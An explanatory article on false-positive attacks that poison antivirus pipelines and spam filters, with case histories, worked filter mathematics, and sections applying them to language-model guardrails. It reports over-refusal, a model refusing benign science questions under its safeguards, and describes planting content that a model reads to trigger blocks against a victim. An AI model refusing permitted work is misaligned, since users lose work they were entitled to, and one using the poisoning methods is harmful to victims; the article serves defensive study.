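# False-Positive Attacks on Antivirus, Spam Filters and Reporting Systems, and Their Lessons for AI Guardrails

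## What a false-positive attack is

A false-positive attack is a deliberate attempt to cause damage by making a protective filter block something harmless. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began detecting a Brother printer installer and an Epson service as malware. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, traced it to hundreds of clean files containing fragments of signatures, which someone had fed to the company's automated systems a day earlier. A signature is a pattern, such as a byte sequence or a file fingerprint, that a scanner uses to recognise known malware.

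Attackers have used the same idea against spam filters, copyright takedown systems and abuse reporting. Since 2024, they have also used it against the safeguards around language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

A filter produces a false positive when it treats a harmless item as harmful, and a false negative when it lets a harmful item through. "Positive" means that the alarm went off, as with a medical test. Virus authors and spammers want false negatives, and most security work is about preventing them. But some people benefit from false positives. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a merchant who wants a security system to treat a competitor's customers as intruders and turn them away.

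Filters also block harmless things when no one is attacking them. An antivirus company might write a careless signature that happens to match a legitimate program. Language models have a similar problem called over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests in ordinary use, which can be severe. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 93% to 56% on a set of graduate-level science questions in independent tests that triggered its safeguards, although nobody had tampered with the questions.

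In a false-positive attack, somebody picks a harmless item and works to make the filter block it. Vendors usually measure a filter by estimating its false-positive rate on a sample of past traffic, which assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker can easily break it. A scanner that wrongly flags one ordinary file in a million may still flag a file that an attacker has prepared every time it scans it.

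### Why rare harms produce so many wrong blocks

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. If the service's filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 900 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are wrong.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Then

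P(harmful | blocked) = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

which here is 900 / 50,895, or about 1.8%. Catching more of the harmful requests barely helps: with *d* at a perfect 100%, 98% of blocks are still wrong. For even half of the blocks to be right, at the original 90%, the filter would have to err on no more than about 1 harmless request in 11,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. His imaginary site produces a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits the performance of such a system, and he expected a human operator to stop paying attention well before the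 alarms got as bad as in the example above.

An attacker gains cover from all this. Two hundred planted false positives a day would raise the total of wrong blocks by 0.4%, and an operator who watches only the total would see nothing odd. The victim's complaint, too, arrives in a queue full of honest errors. (The 98% figure alone doesn't show that the filter is a bad one. It inconveniences 1 harmless request in 200, and whether that is a fair price depends on what the 900 right blocks prevented.)

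### Where the threshold sits

That price can be written down. Call the cost of a wrong block *C*<sub>fp</sub> and the cost of a wrong pass *C*<sub>fn</sub>, let correct decisions cost nothing, and let *p* be the filter's estimate of the probability that an item is harmful. Blocking the item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>fp</sub>, since a block does damage only if the item was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>fn</sub>. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

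*p* > *C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *C*<sub>fn</sub>).

At exact equality, neither choice is better. Ling and Sheng (2008) give this derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. They note that where the harmful class is rare, missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm, as in a cancer test or a search for a bomb at an airport.

If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, a filter should block any item that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%, so it is rational to block an item that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) compares this to a bank declining a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

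The low threshold also makes the attacker's job easy. If a filter rates a harmless document as 0.2% likely to be harmful, the odds are 1 to 499. An attacker must add enough suspicious-looking material to multiply those odds by 499 to push the document over a 50% threshold, but only by about 5 to push it over a 1% threshold. Designers choose a low threshold despite this weakness because it makes harmful material harder to smuggle past the filter.

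Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter built on this reasoning. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The filter deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which makes a wrong block less harmful and so, by the formula, justifies a still lower threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter on a more detailed account of benign uses, and in its tests the number of biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Better discrimination can therefore remove many false positives without a decision to tolerate more misses. However, when Anthropic redeployed the same model with a new cybersecurity filter, it accepted more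 wrong flags on routine coding and debugging.

The simple formula relies on Ling and Sheng's assumption that each kind of mistake does the same harm for every item. An average may be good enough for accidental errors, which fall more or less anywhere. But an attacker looks for the item whose blocking does the most harm, such as a printer driver used on a great many computers or a rival's busiest web page, and that harm can be far greater than the figure used to set the threshold.

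### Four routes to a wrong block

The attacker can manipulate the data the filter learns from, the supply of samples used to make its rules, the content it inspects, or the channel people use to complain.

Barreno and colleagues offer the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which has three axes. The first separates *causative* attacks, which alter what a system learns, from *exploratory* attacks, which exploit the mistakes a trained system already makes without changing it. The second separates *integrity* attacks, which aim at false negatives, from *availability* attacks, which usually aim at false positives. The third runs from attacks on one particular item to attacks on a broad class of items. False-positive attacks are one kind of availability attack. Barreno and colleagues also include sending spam under a victim's address, which floods the victim's inbox with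 bounced messages and angry replies without any filter making a mistake.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) calls causative attacks *poisoning* and exploratory attacks *evasion*, names that are now common. "Evasion" is an awkward word for the attacks described here, because the attacker wants to set off the alarm.

Poisoning the training data means planting false examples in it. Against a spam filter, the attacker sends messages that mix obvious spam with words from the victim's ordinary mail. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it associates the ordinary words with spam and begins to block legitimate messages that contain them. The attack fails if the operator never trains on the planted messages, but many operators train on everything that arrives. Barreno and colleagues, who call this a causative availability attack, carried out attacks of this type on SpamBayes,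 a widely studied spam filter.

When a filter's rules are generated automatically, an attacker can corrupt them through the samples used to write them. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes an antivirus pipeline that collects suspicious files from customers and other companies, analyses and classifies them, and generates signatures. A crafted file fed into this pipeline can produce a signature that matches clean software. This attack is also causative, but it may take far less material than poisoning a statistical filter, because one sample can be enough to produce a rule, whereas planted training examples have to outweigh the legitimate ones.

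Network defences had the same weakness. Barreno and colleagues describe the "allergy attack" that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that wrote rules to block computer worms. The attacker's machine first scanned the network so that Autograph would class it as infected. The machine then sent traffic imitating legitimate requests to a chosen service, and Autograph wrote a rule that blocked the service's real users.

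An attacker who can't influence a filter's training or rules can still put alarming material into something the filter will read. This is called an exploratory availability attack. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues found few examples of it against learning systems. They suspected that attackers who couldn't influence training had easier ways to take down a service.

Language models have weakened that argument because they read so much untrusted content, meaning text or files that the user did not write. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results, files and its memory of earlier conversations, and warns users that content they didn't type can trigger a block. It also says that a user who switches back to the original model may be blocked again while the offending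 request is still part of the conversation. A planted passage could presumably keep triggering blocks in the same way.

The complaint channel may involve no classifier. The attacker sends a service a takedown notice (a demand to remove material) falsely claiming that a lawful page infringes copyright, or reports an innocent account for abuse, and the service acts on the claim. Barreno and colleagues designed their taxonomy for learning systems, so it fits this route only loosely. A false complaint that leads straight to a removal is closest to an exploratory attack, since it changes nothing in the filter. If the service later trains a filter on its complaints, the same false report becomes a poisoning attack.

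### What a language-model guardrail consists of

A guardrail is any safeguard that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against users who try to trick models into harmful answers, uses it only for checks outside the model and treats the model's own safety training as a separate layer. Both layers can produce a false positive, and the user often can't tell which one did.

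The inner layer consists of trained refusals. The developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, and the model writes a refusal as text, like any other answer.

Guard models are separate, usually smaller models that label the main model's requests and answers safe or unsafe. One may check the request before it reaches the main model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. Wang and colleagues also describe checks that run while the main model is working. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation from 2024 describes a service that runs both request and answer through classifiers, which grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. A flagged request returns an error, while a flagged answer comes back empty or cut short. More recent Microsoft documentation describes a guardrail as a collection of controls, each specifying a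 risk, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take.

Providers also look for patterns of misuse over time, separately from the check on each message, and can restrict or close an account. Anthropic is working "account trust signals" into its safeguards, partly to reduce false positives. Reliable signals would help innocent users, but if planted content could make an account look untrustworthy, a single attack might keep harming its victim after the conversation ended. Even a one-off block can cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters stop before any answer appears, including some about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

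Any of these checks can also break down, so the designer has to decide whether the system then fails closed, blocking whatever it could not check, or fails open, letting it through. According to the 2024 documentation, Microsoft's filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the response includes an error message to that effect. With Cisco's guardrail for AI agents, the operator chooses what happens when the checking service returns an unusable reply. The manual, *Fail modes*, recommends failing open, although failing closed makes a misconfiguration impossible to overlook.

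If a system fails closed, a false-positive attacker can do the same damage by breaking the check as by fooling it. Barreno and colleagues described a version of this for spam filters that analysed images, which was slow at the time. An attacker could send a flood of messages with pictures attached to delay everyone's mail, and perhaps block some of it, without making any legitimate message look like spam.

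## Antivirus products tricked into quarantining clean files

Antivirus software can delete or lock away almost any file on the computer it protects, so one bad signature can stop thousands of computers within hours. On 21 April 2010, a faulty routine signature update from McAfee, then one of the largest antivirus companies, caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. Windows needs svchost.exe to run background services, but the software tried to delete the file or quarantine it (move it to where it can't run). KrebsOnSecurity (2010) reported that day that affected PCs restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

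### McAfee's faulty update

McAfee's signature for Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks system files, was too broad to tell the virus from the genuine svchost.exe. Testing should have caught this, but in AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010), a McAfee executive blamed a recent change to the company's test environment. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), an IT worker's notes on a question-and-answer session with a McAfee engineer, reports that an employee who had worked there for about 15 years had reconfigured the environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody restored the standard set-up. This hid the false positive, which occurred on Windows XP Service Pack 3.

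McAfee declined to say how many computers it had disabled. It first said the problem affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts, then changed this to "a small percentage" after customers objected, according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported outside guesses of as many as 300,000 machines. McAfee said it protected 60 million business users, and half of one percent of that is 300,000, so the guess may have been calculated from the estimate McAfee withdrew. The share of accounts affected is also a poor measure of the damage within each one. A customer with 850 users estimated that more than 400 had been hit, and InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reported that one multinational had 50,000 PCs restarting.

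CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that a faulty McAfee update led about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals to postpone some elective surgery and stop treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. It also reported that police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee withdrew the update and posted a corrected one the same day, but recovery was slow because PCs stuck in a cycle of restarts could not receive it, according to the same article. Companies had used McAfee's central management tool to send the bad update to all their machines at once. They could not use it to repair the machines, DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted, because the machines had lost their network connections. Technicians had to go from one PC to the next. One security executive estimated half an hour per machine, so repairing a multinational's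 50,000 PCs would have taken 25,000 hours.

McAfee offered to reimburse home and home-office customers for "reasonable expenses" in cleaning up after a false positive, such as a technician's visit. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called this unusual. Some security firms had offered insurance against malware their products missed, but they rarely paid for damage from false positives. Business customers got a year of McAfee's automated "health check" service. The offer apparently did not cover losses such as a day's missed business.

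McAfee also added tests for updates that affected critical system files, and planned a whitelist of files known to be safe among them, stored in its cloud service, as a further check on false positives. Each update would pass through a main laboratory, a second laboratory and McAfee's own IT department before reaching customers. Customers could send McAfee their standard PC set-up to test against. Automated controls would prevent anyone from leaving the test environment in an altered state again, and McAfee promised to make it easier to return to earlier signatures.

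The engineer admitted that McAfee also had no quick way to recall an update, because copies went out to many mirror servers and there was no central one to unplug. One official recommendation to customers was to wait before installing updates and let others find the faults. The notes include the question, "What happens if everybody delays?" The faults would then be found later, and everyone would go longer without protection from new malware.

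### How antivirus companies came to copy one another's mistakes

McAfee's own staff wrote the signature that disabled its customers' PCs. An attacker who wants the same result has to get a vendor to write a bad signature, and by 2010 the large vendors had machines that wrote signatures with little human involvement. They had little choice. A virus laboratory could receive tens of thousands of samples a day, and a piece of malware might circulate only briefly before its makers replaced it. Batchelder and Jia's account of Microsoft's system shows how a file travelled through such a pipeline:

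1. The company collects suspicious files from its customers and from the rest of the industry, along with telemetry, the reports that customers' copies of the software send back about what they have met.
2. Machines take each file apart and also run it in isolation to see what it does. They scan it with other companies' products and record those verdicts as well.
3. A classifier combines the results with the file's reputation, decides whether it is malicious and assigns it to a malware family.
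4. The system generates the signature that seems to fit best. A *static* signature matches a known file, while a *proactive* one is meant to match new variants too.
5. The system checks the signature against a large collection of clean files and releases it, then watches the telemetry for false positives.

Other vendors' verdicts are useful evidence. A Kaspersky analyst pointed out that if ten vendors call a file a Trojan downloader, an eleventh knows where to start looking. But the ten verdicts are much weaker evidence if nine of the vendors copied the tenth.

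Much of this sharing went through VirusTotal, a service founded in 2004. Anyone can upload a file and see the results from many antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies receive new samples. To test how far a single wrong verdict would spread, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

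Kaspersky then repeated the test with more files and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files that Kaspersky had labelled malicious. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the company's account of the experiment, explains why some later versions of the story mention ten files and others 20. It gives no result for the ten unlabelled files, which would have made a useful control group. It also includes the caveat that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting unknown malware) rather than copying.

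Magnus Kalkuhl, the analyst who presented the experiment, blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. A cheap test might run a million files past each scanner, too many to check by hand. Testers therefore treated many files as malicious because other scanners had flagged them or they came from a trusted source. A product that correctly ignored a clean file could then lose marks for "missing" it, so vendors had a commercial reason to copy one another's errors. Kalkuhl admitted that Kaspersky's products had sometimes been influenced in the same way.

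The Slovak antivirus company ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, thought the demonstration overstated the problem. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and that at least one had only called them "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. It added that at least two products had reportedly begun to flag a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings. If so, a vendor's automated system may have generalised from the fake detections to a whole class of harmless programs.

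ESET argued that vendors had failed to validate samples and should start doing so. It did not accept that better product tests would solve the problem. The two companies' differences turned out to be small. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley agreed that a false positive could spread from one vendor to another. They defended using multiple scanners as a starting point for analysis, but not as a substitute for it.

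Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test some time before 2012. It sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, told the laboratory they were clean, and never labelled them malicious itself. According to its chief executive, Boris Sharov, in KrebsOnSecurity (2015), seven products flagged the files at once, and half of the products did a week later. If Sharov's account is accurate, an attacker can start a cascade without an antivirus company's help, because mistakes by a few scanners can be enough.

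### The attack on Microsoft in 2013

Microsoft's system issued three false positives, including the Brother and Epson ones of 7 March 2013. It misclassified the Brother printer installer as a Trojan that installs other malware, the Epson service as a fake security program, and a utility called File Scout as a different Trojan. Jia and Batchelder say that Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours.

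Batchelder and Jia date the first wave of the attack from 6 March to 12 April. In that period, someone submitted about 300 altered clean files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. None of the files had ever appeared on a customer's computer. The attacker had inserted pieces of antivirus signatures into the resource sections of legitimate Windows programs. These sections store icons, text and similar data, so the inserted bytes could remain there without running. In one printer file, the signature fragment replaced a stretch of empty bytes.

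The fragments alone triggered other vendors' scanners. Many vendors shared the files onward and wrote signatures for them, so Microsoft's system received what looked like independent confirmation that the files were malicious. Its own analysis did not correct the error because it treated the files as obfuscated samples, meaning malware disguised to defeat analysis, and so did not count harmless-looking code as evidence that they were clean.

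The system then selected a proactive signature, to catch other versions of the supposed malware, and built it from the clean part of the program. The genuine Brother installer contained the same code, so the signature matched it too. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's signatures produced the same false positive.

Microsoft already had safeguards against false positives, including large collections of clean files, a validation stage for signatures and live monitoring, but they did not stop the release. The most likely reason is that the collections lacked the files involved. Sharov acknowledged the same limitation at Dr.Web, saying "we are unable to gather all the clean files in the world". He also claimed that a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled in this way, but Microsoft's system did analyse the files and misclassified them.

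Chung and Mok had warned of this danger seven years earlier in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). They presented their attack on automated worm defences as potentially more serious than the known problem that automatic signatures did poorly against worms that changed form. They acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had already discussed the general idea, but they knew of no demonstration of its practical effect on a real intrusion-detection system and set out to provide one. They targeted defences at the edge of a network. The attack on Microsoft applied the idea to files, and its effects could spread further because antivirus vendors shared samples and verdicts.

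A second wave began on 29 April and was still going in October, when Batchelder and Jia presented their findings. The attacker submitted about 2,000 junk files containing signature fragments, to attract detections from vendors whose verdicts others trusted. But the files seemed designed to exploit a different weakness, in some of Microsoft's static signatures. These signatures identified a file by its CRC, a short checksum designed to catch accidental errors in data. Two different files can have the same CRC, which is called a collision. A common 32-bit CRC has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and the arithmetic is simple enough that anyone can give a file a chosen value by working out which four bytes to change.

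In principle, an attacker could craft a bad file with the same checksum as a victim's program, then persuade a vendor to write a signature for the bad file that would also block the victim's program. One of the junk files did have the same checksum as VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old Nintendo games. Batchelder and Jia called the result "almost" a false positive. They thought the junk files were tests of the system's weak points, and they described a deliberate attack on a chosen victim as something for the future. Microsoft searched the previous three months for signs of such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

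The company matched its changes to the weaknesses it had found:

| Weakness | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
| The system built signatures from the clean parts of altered files | It began to detect altered clean files automatically, and to write only static signatures for them |
| The checksums in static signatures allowed collisions | It required a match on SHA-1, a much longer fingerprint |
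| Attackers might send false telemetry to damage a file's reputation | It began to monitor telemetry for anomalies |
| Vendors' detections and sharing artificially raised suspicion of a file | It asked those sharing samples to attest where they came from, stopped its automation giving "credit" for detections, raised awareness of the problem and helped set up a working group across vendors |

The first two changes depended on each other. Writing only static signatures for altered files kept the system from condemning the clean code inside them, but if those signatures had still relied on a weak checksum, the attacker could have switched to collisions. SHA-1 closes off that route because its fingerprints are 160 bits long. (Researchers did produce two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017, but they designed both files. Matching a program that someone else has already published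 is a far harder problem.)

Telemetry was harder to judge. Only about 1 in 100,000 of the computers that reported to Microsoft used Tor. Those computers appeared to be infected at four times the normal rate, which might have been a sign of planted reports, but Microsoft found no evidence of any.

The attestation rule addressed a problem that no single company could fix. Two of the crafted files had ended up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory in Germany. Vendors had passed them to sample-sharing services, which had passed them to the testers. A vendor that correctly ignored the two files risked a lower score, a problem Kalkuhl had complained about three years before.

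### Who planted the files

Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the attacker. "It doesn't really matter who it was," he said, because the whole industry had built its systems on trust and needed to fix them. He was quoted in an August 2015 Reuters story, which the Australian site iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The story relied on two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, who alleged that for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013, the company had secretly tricked its rivals' products into flagging clean files. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

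The two sources said Kaspersky's researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how competitors' products detected viruses, then inserted bad code into a common piece of software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. They said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his products. They also said the sabotage intensified when the 2010 experiment failed to change the industry's behaviour.

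Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied all the allegations, saying that it had run a single, public experiment in 2010 with harmless files and that its accusers were disgruntled former employees. Later that month, Reuters asked about emails it had obtained from anonymous sources. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied in a second statement that the emails might not be genuine and that Reuters was taking supposed remarks out of context.

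Eugene Kaspersky also said that his company had been a victim. In November 2012 its products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, the game centre of the Russian internet company Mail.ru, and QQ, a Chinese messaging program. Kaspersky (2015) wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that for several months beforehand his laboratory had received several dozen slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and other channels. Someone had inserted malicious code at the places where automatic systems would look for it.

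Kaspersky's system stored the altered copies as malware. When the programs' real owners later released new versions, the system flagged those versions because they closely resembled the stored files. The delay would have made the cause hard to trace, since the harm began with an ordinary update from a legitimate company, long after the planted files had arrived.

The ex-employees' account fits the methods that victims described, and Kaspersky had complained publicly about copycats. But the methods were already known by then, and the sources declined to describe any particular attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Microsoft, AVG and Avast declined to comment. Sharov, who ran a competing company, thought it unclear whether Kaspersky would have attacked its rivals deliberately, and questioned the timing of the story. The false positives of 2012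 are consistent with Kaspersky's denial but can't prove it, since Kaspersky could have been both a culprit and a victim.

Avast had found a large number of doctored network drivers, repeated for different language versions, and its chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Vendors hit by the attacks met privately in Berlin in October 2013. According to Kaspersky, they considered whether the attacker was a rival antivirus company or a powerful malware author trying to learn how to avoid detection.

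Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, or whether the attacks on Microsoft, Kaspersky, Avast and AVG had a common source. The total damage is also unknown, since antivirus products produce false positives for many reasons and companies often catch them after only a few customers have noticed. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, remembered waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, with the last in early 2013. He said they stopped after AVG built filters for them.

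### What vendors and VirusTotal did about copied verdicts

Security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly because companies had grown more reluctant to accept a competitor's verdict. VirusTotal, by then owned by Google, also began to supply evidence that files were clean. In its "trusted source" project, large software developers gave it catalogues of their files. If a scanner flagged one of these files, VirusTotal alerted the scanner's vendor. It also labelled the file when sharing it with other antivirus companies, so that they could ignore the mistaken detection instead of copying it. VirusTotal (2015) reported that vendors corrected more than 6,000 false positives in the first week, when Microsoft was the only participating developer.

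VirusTotal's project acts mainly after a scanner has made a mistake. *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (Grooten, 2015) describes a parallel scheme, the Clean file Metadata eXchange, which was meant to prevent mistakes by giving vendors information about clean files in advance. Both approaches suit big companies' published software better than a small developer's program or a new release that is not yet on a list. The Steam incident shows why new releases matter, since it began with updated versions. A later service can cover new releases (VirusTotal, 2018). Developers upload files privately, and VirusTotal scans them regularly with the latest signatures. If a scanner flags a file, VirusTotal shares it only with that scanner's vendor.

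In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring any antivirus company that wanted to receive other scanners' results through its data service to add its own scanner to the public site (*Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). New scanners also had to show a certification or independent reviews that followed the testing standards of AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. VirusTotal reminded users of its existing rule that antivirus companies should not automatically use its data as the main basis for a signature, or copy another vendor's signature without examining the file themselves. It said it would cut off users who would not comply.

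The public-scanner requirement made it harder for a company to take verdicts without contributing any. It could not prevent copying by itself, because a vendor can display its scanner publicly and still copy other vendors' verdicts. VirusTotal can see which products flag a file and when, but timing alone doesn't prove copying, because two companies that analyse the same file independently may also reach the same verdict a few hours apart.

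A developer whose program is wrongly flagged today has to complain to each antivirus company separately. VirusTotal produces no verdicts of its own and can't remove anyone else's. Its page *I am experiencing a false positive* tells developers to scan the file again, in case the vendor has already fixed the mistake, and then to contact each vendor that still flags it. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* lists addresses or forms for more than a hundred scanning services. It also warns that even five detections out of 60 do not automatically mean a file is bad. That is sensible advice after the experiments of 2010, but developers may find it hard to persuade customers who have seen five warnings.

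Independent laboratories now test for false positives as well as missed malware. Virus Bulletin, which certifies security products, has refused awards to otherwise good products because they blocked too many legitimate files or emails. In its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives ran products against a set of clean files and marked which false alarms involved digitally signed files. A digital signature identifies a program's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, so a false alarm on a signed file is harder to justify. The laboratory argues that even a false alarm on an old or obscure program deserves attention, because the same fault could later affect an important one.

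Testers still have to decide how much each kind of mistake should count. AMTSO's *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018) adapts William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. AMTSO doubts that users would accept ten malicious files running on their computers to save one clean file from detection, since users keep demanding better protection and the techniques that provide it often cause more false positives. Whatever weights a tester chooses, a product could pass every test on ordinary clean files and still generate a bad signature from a file crafted to cause one.

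### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

If a bad signature gets through every check, the remaining defence is to limit how many computers receive it before someone notices. The security company CrowdStrike had no such limit for some of its updates on 19 July 2024, when one of them crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crash came from a fault in the update, not a false positive. According to the company's root-cause analysis, published that August, the update to its detection rules used 21 input values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with it.

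CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But its frequent updates to detection rules went to all customers at once after passing an automated check, which was itself faulty. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad update after 78 minutes. As with McAfee 14 years earlier, this protected computers that had not yet received the update but could not repair those that had already crashed. Someone had to start many of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Afterwards, the company began releasing rule updates in stages too, starting with its own machines and a small group of others, and gave customers more control over when they received them.

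Staged release works well against faults like McAfee's and CrowdStrike's, which show up on any computer with a common set-up. It is weaker against a false-positive attack on a less common program. If a share *q* of computers has the targeted program, and the vendor first tries an update on *n* computers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them has the program is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

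If a printer installer is on 1 computer in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 computers has less than a 10% chance of including one that has it. The vendor would need about 30,000 computers to raise the chance to 95%, and the trial would have to last long enough for the scanner to reach the file and for somebody to report the problem. Until the trial ends, everyone outside it goes without the new signatures, including those that detect real malware.

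## Spam filters trained to block legitimate mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, published by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in 2008, describes the poisoning attacks on SpamBayes mentioned earlier, which train the filter to treat words from legitimate mail as signs of spam. SpamBayes had been downloaded more than 700,000 times, and BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin used much the same filtering method.

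### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes trains on messages that already carry a label, either "spam" or "ham", the trade's word for legitimate mail. For each word, it counts how many messages of each kind contain it. (Strictly, it counts "tokens", which include names, misspellings and pieces of the message header.) Let *N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) the numbers that contain the word *w*. The word's raw score is

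*P*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / (*N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub>*N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*)).

A word that appears only in ham scores 0, and a word that appears only in spam scores 1.

Take a word that appears in 40 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages. Its raw score is 0.20, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker now sends 100 messages containing the word, about 1% of the training mail, and the filter trains on them as spam. There are now 5,100 spam messages, 110 of which contain the word, and the score becomes

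(5,000 × 110) / (5,000 × 110 + 5,100 × 40) = 0.73.

The word now counts as a sign of spam, although legitimate senders use it exactly as often as before.

The spam scores of common words are harder to raise. A word in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages also starts at 0.20, but the same 100 attack messages raise its score only to 0.23. If a rare word has appeared in two legitimate messages and no spam, the attack raises its score from 0 to 0.98. But Nelson (2010) points out in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that rare words are also less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block, so the attacker can't rely on them alone.

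Two messages are thin evidence about a word, so SpamBayes smooths the raw score by mixing it with a default value:

*f*(*w*) = [*s* / (*s* + *N*(*w*))] *x* + [*N*(*w*) / (*s* + *N*(*w*))] *P*<sub>S</sub>(*w*).

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the score assumed for a word the filter has never seen, and *s* is the weight given to that assumption. With *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the attack raises the smoothed score of the word in the first example from 0.21 to 0.73. Smoothing gives little protection because the attack messages add to *N*(*w*), which makes the false score look well supported.

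To judge a new message *E*, SpamBayes picks out up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the *n* words it has picked by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

*H*(*E*) = 1 − χ²<sub>2*n*</sub>(−2 Σ log *f*(*w*)),

where χ²<sub>2*n*</sub> is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. *H*(*E*) is close to 1 when the words look like spam. A second quantity, *S*(*E*), uses 1 − *f*(*w*) in place of *f*(*w*) and is close to 1 when they look like ham. The message's score is

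*I*(*E*) = (1 + *H*(*E*) − *S*(*E*)) / 2.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

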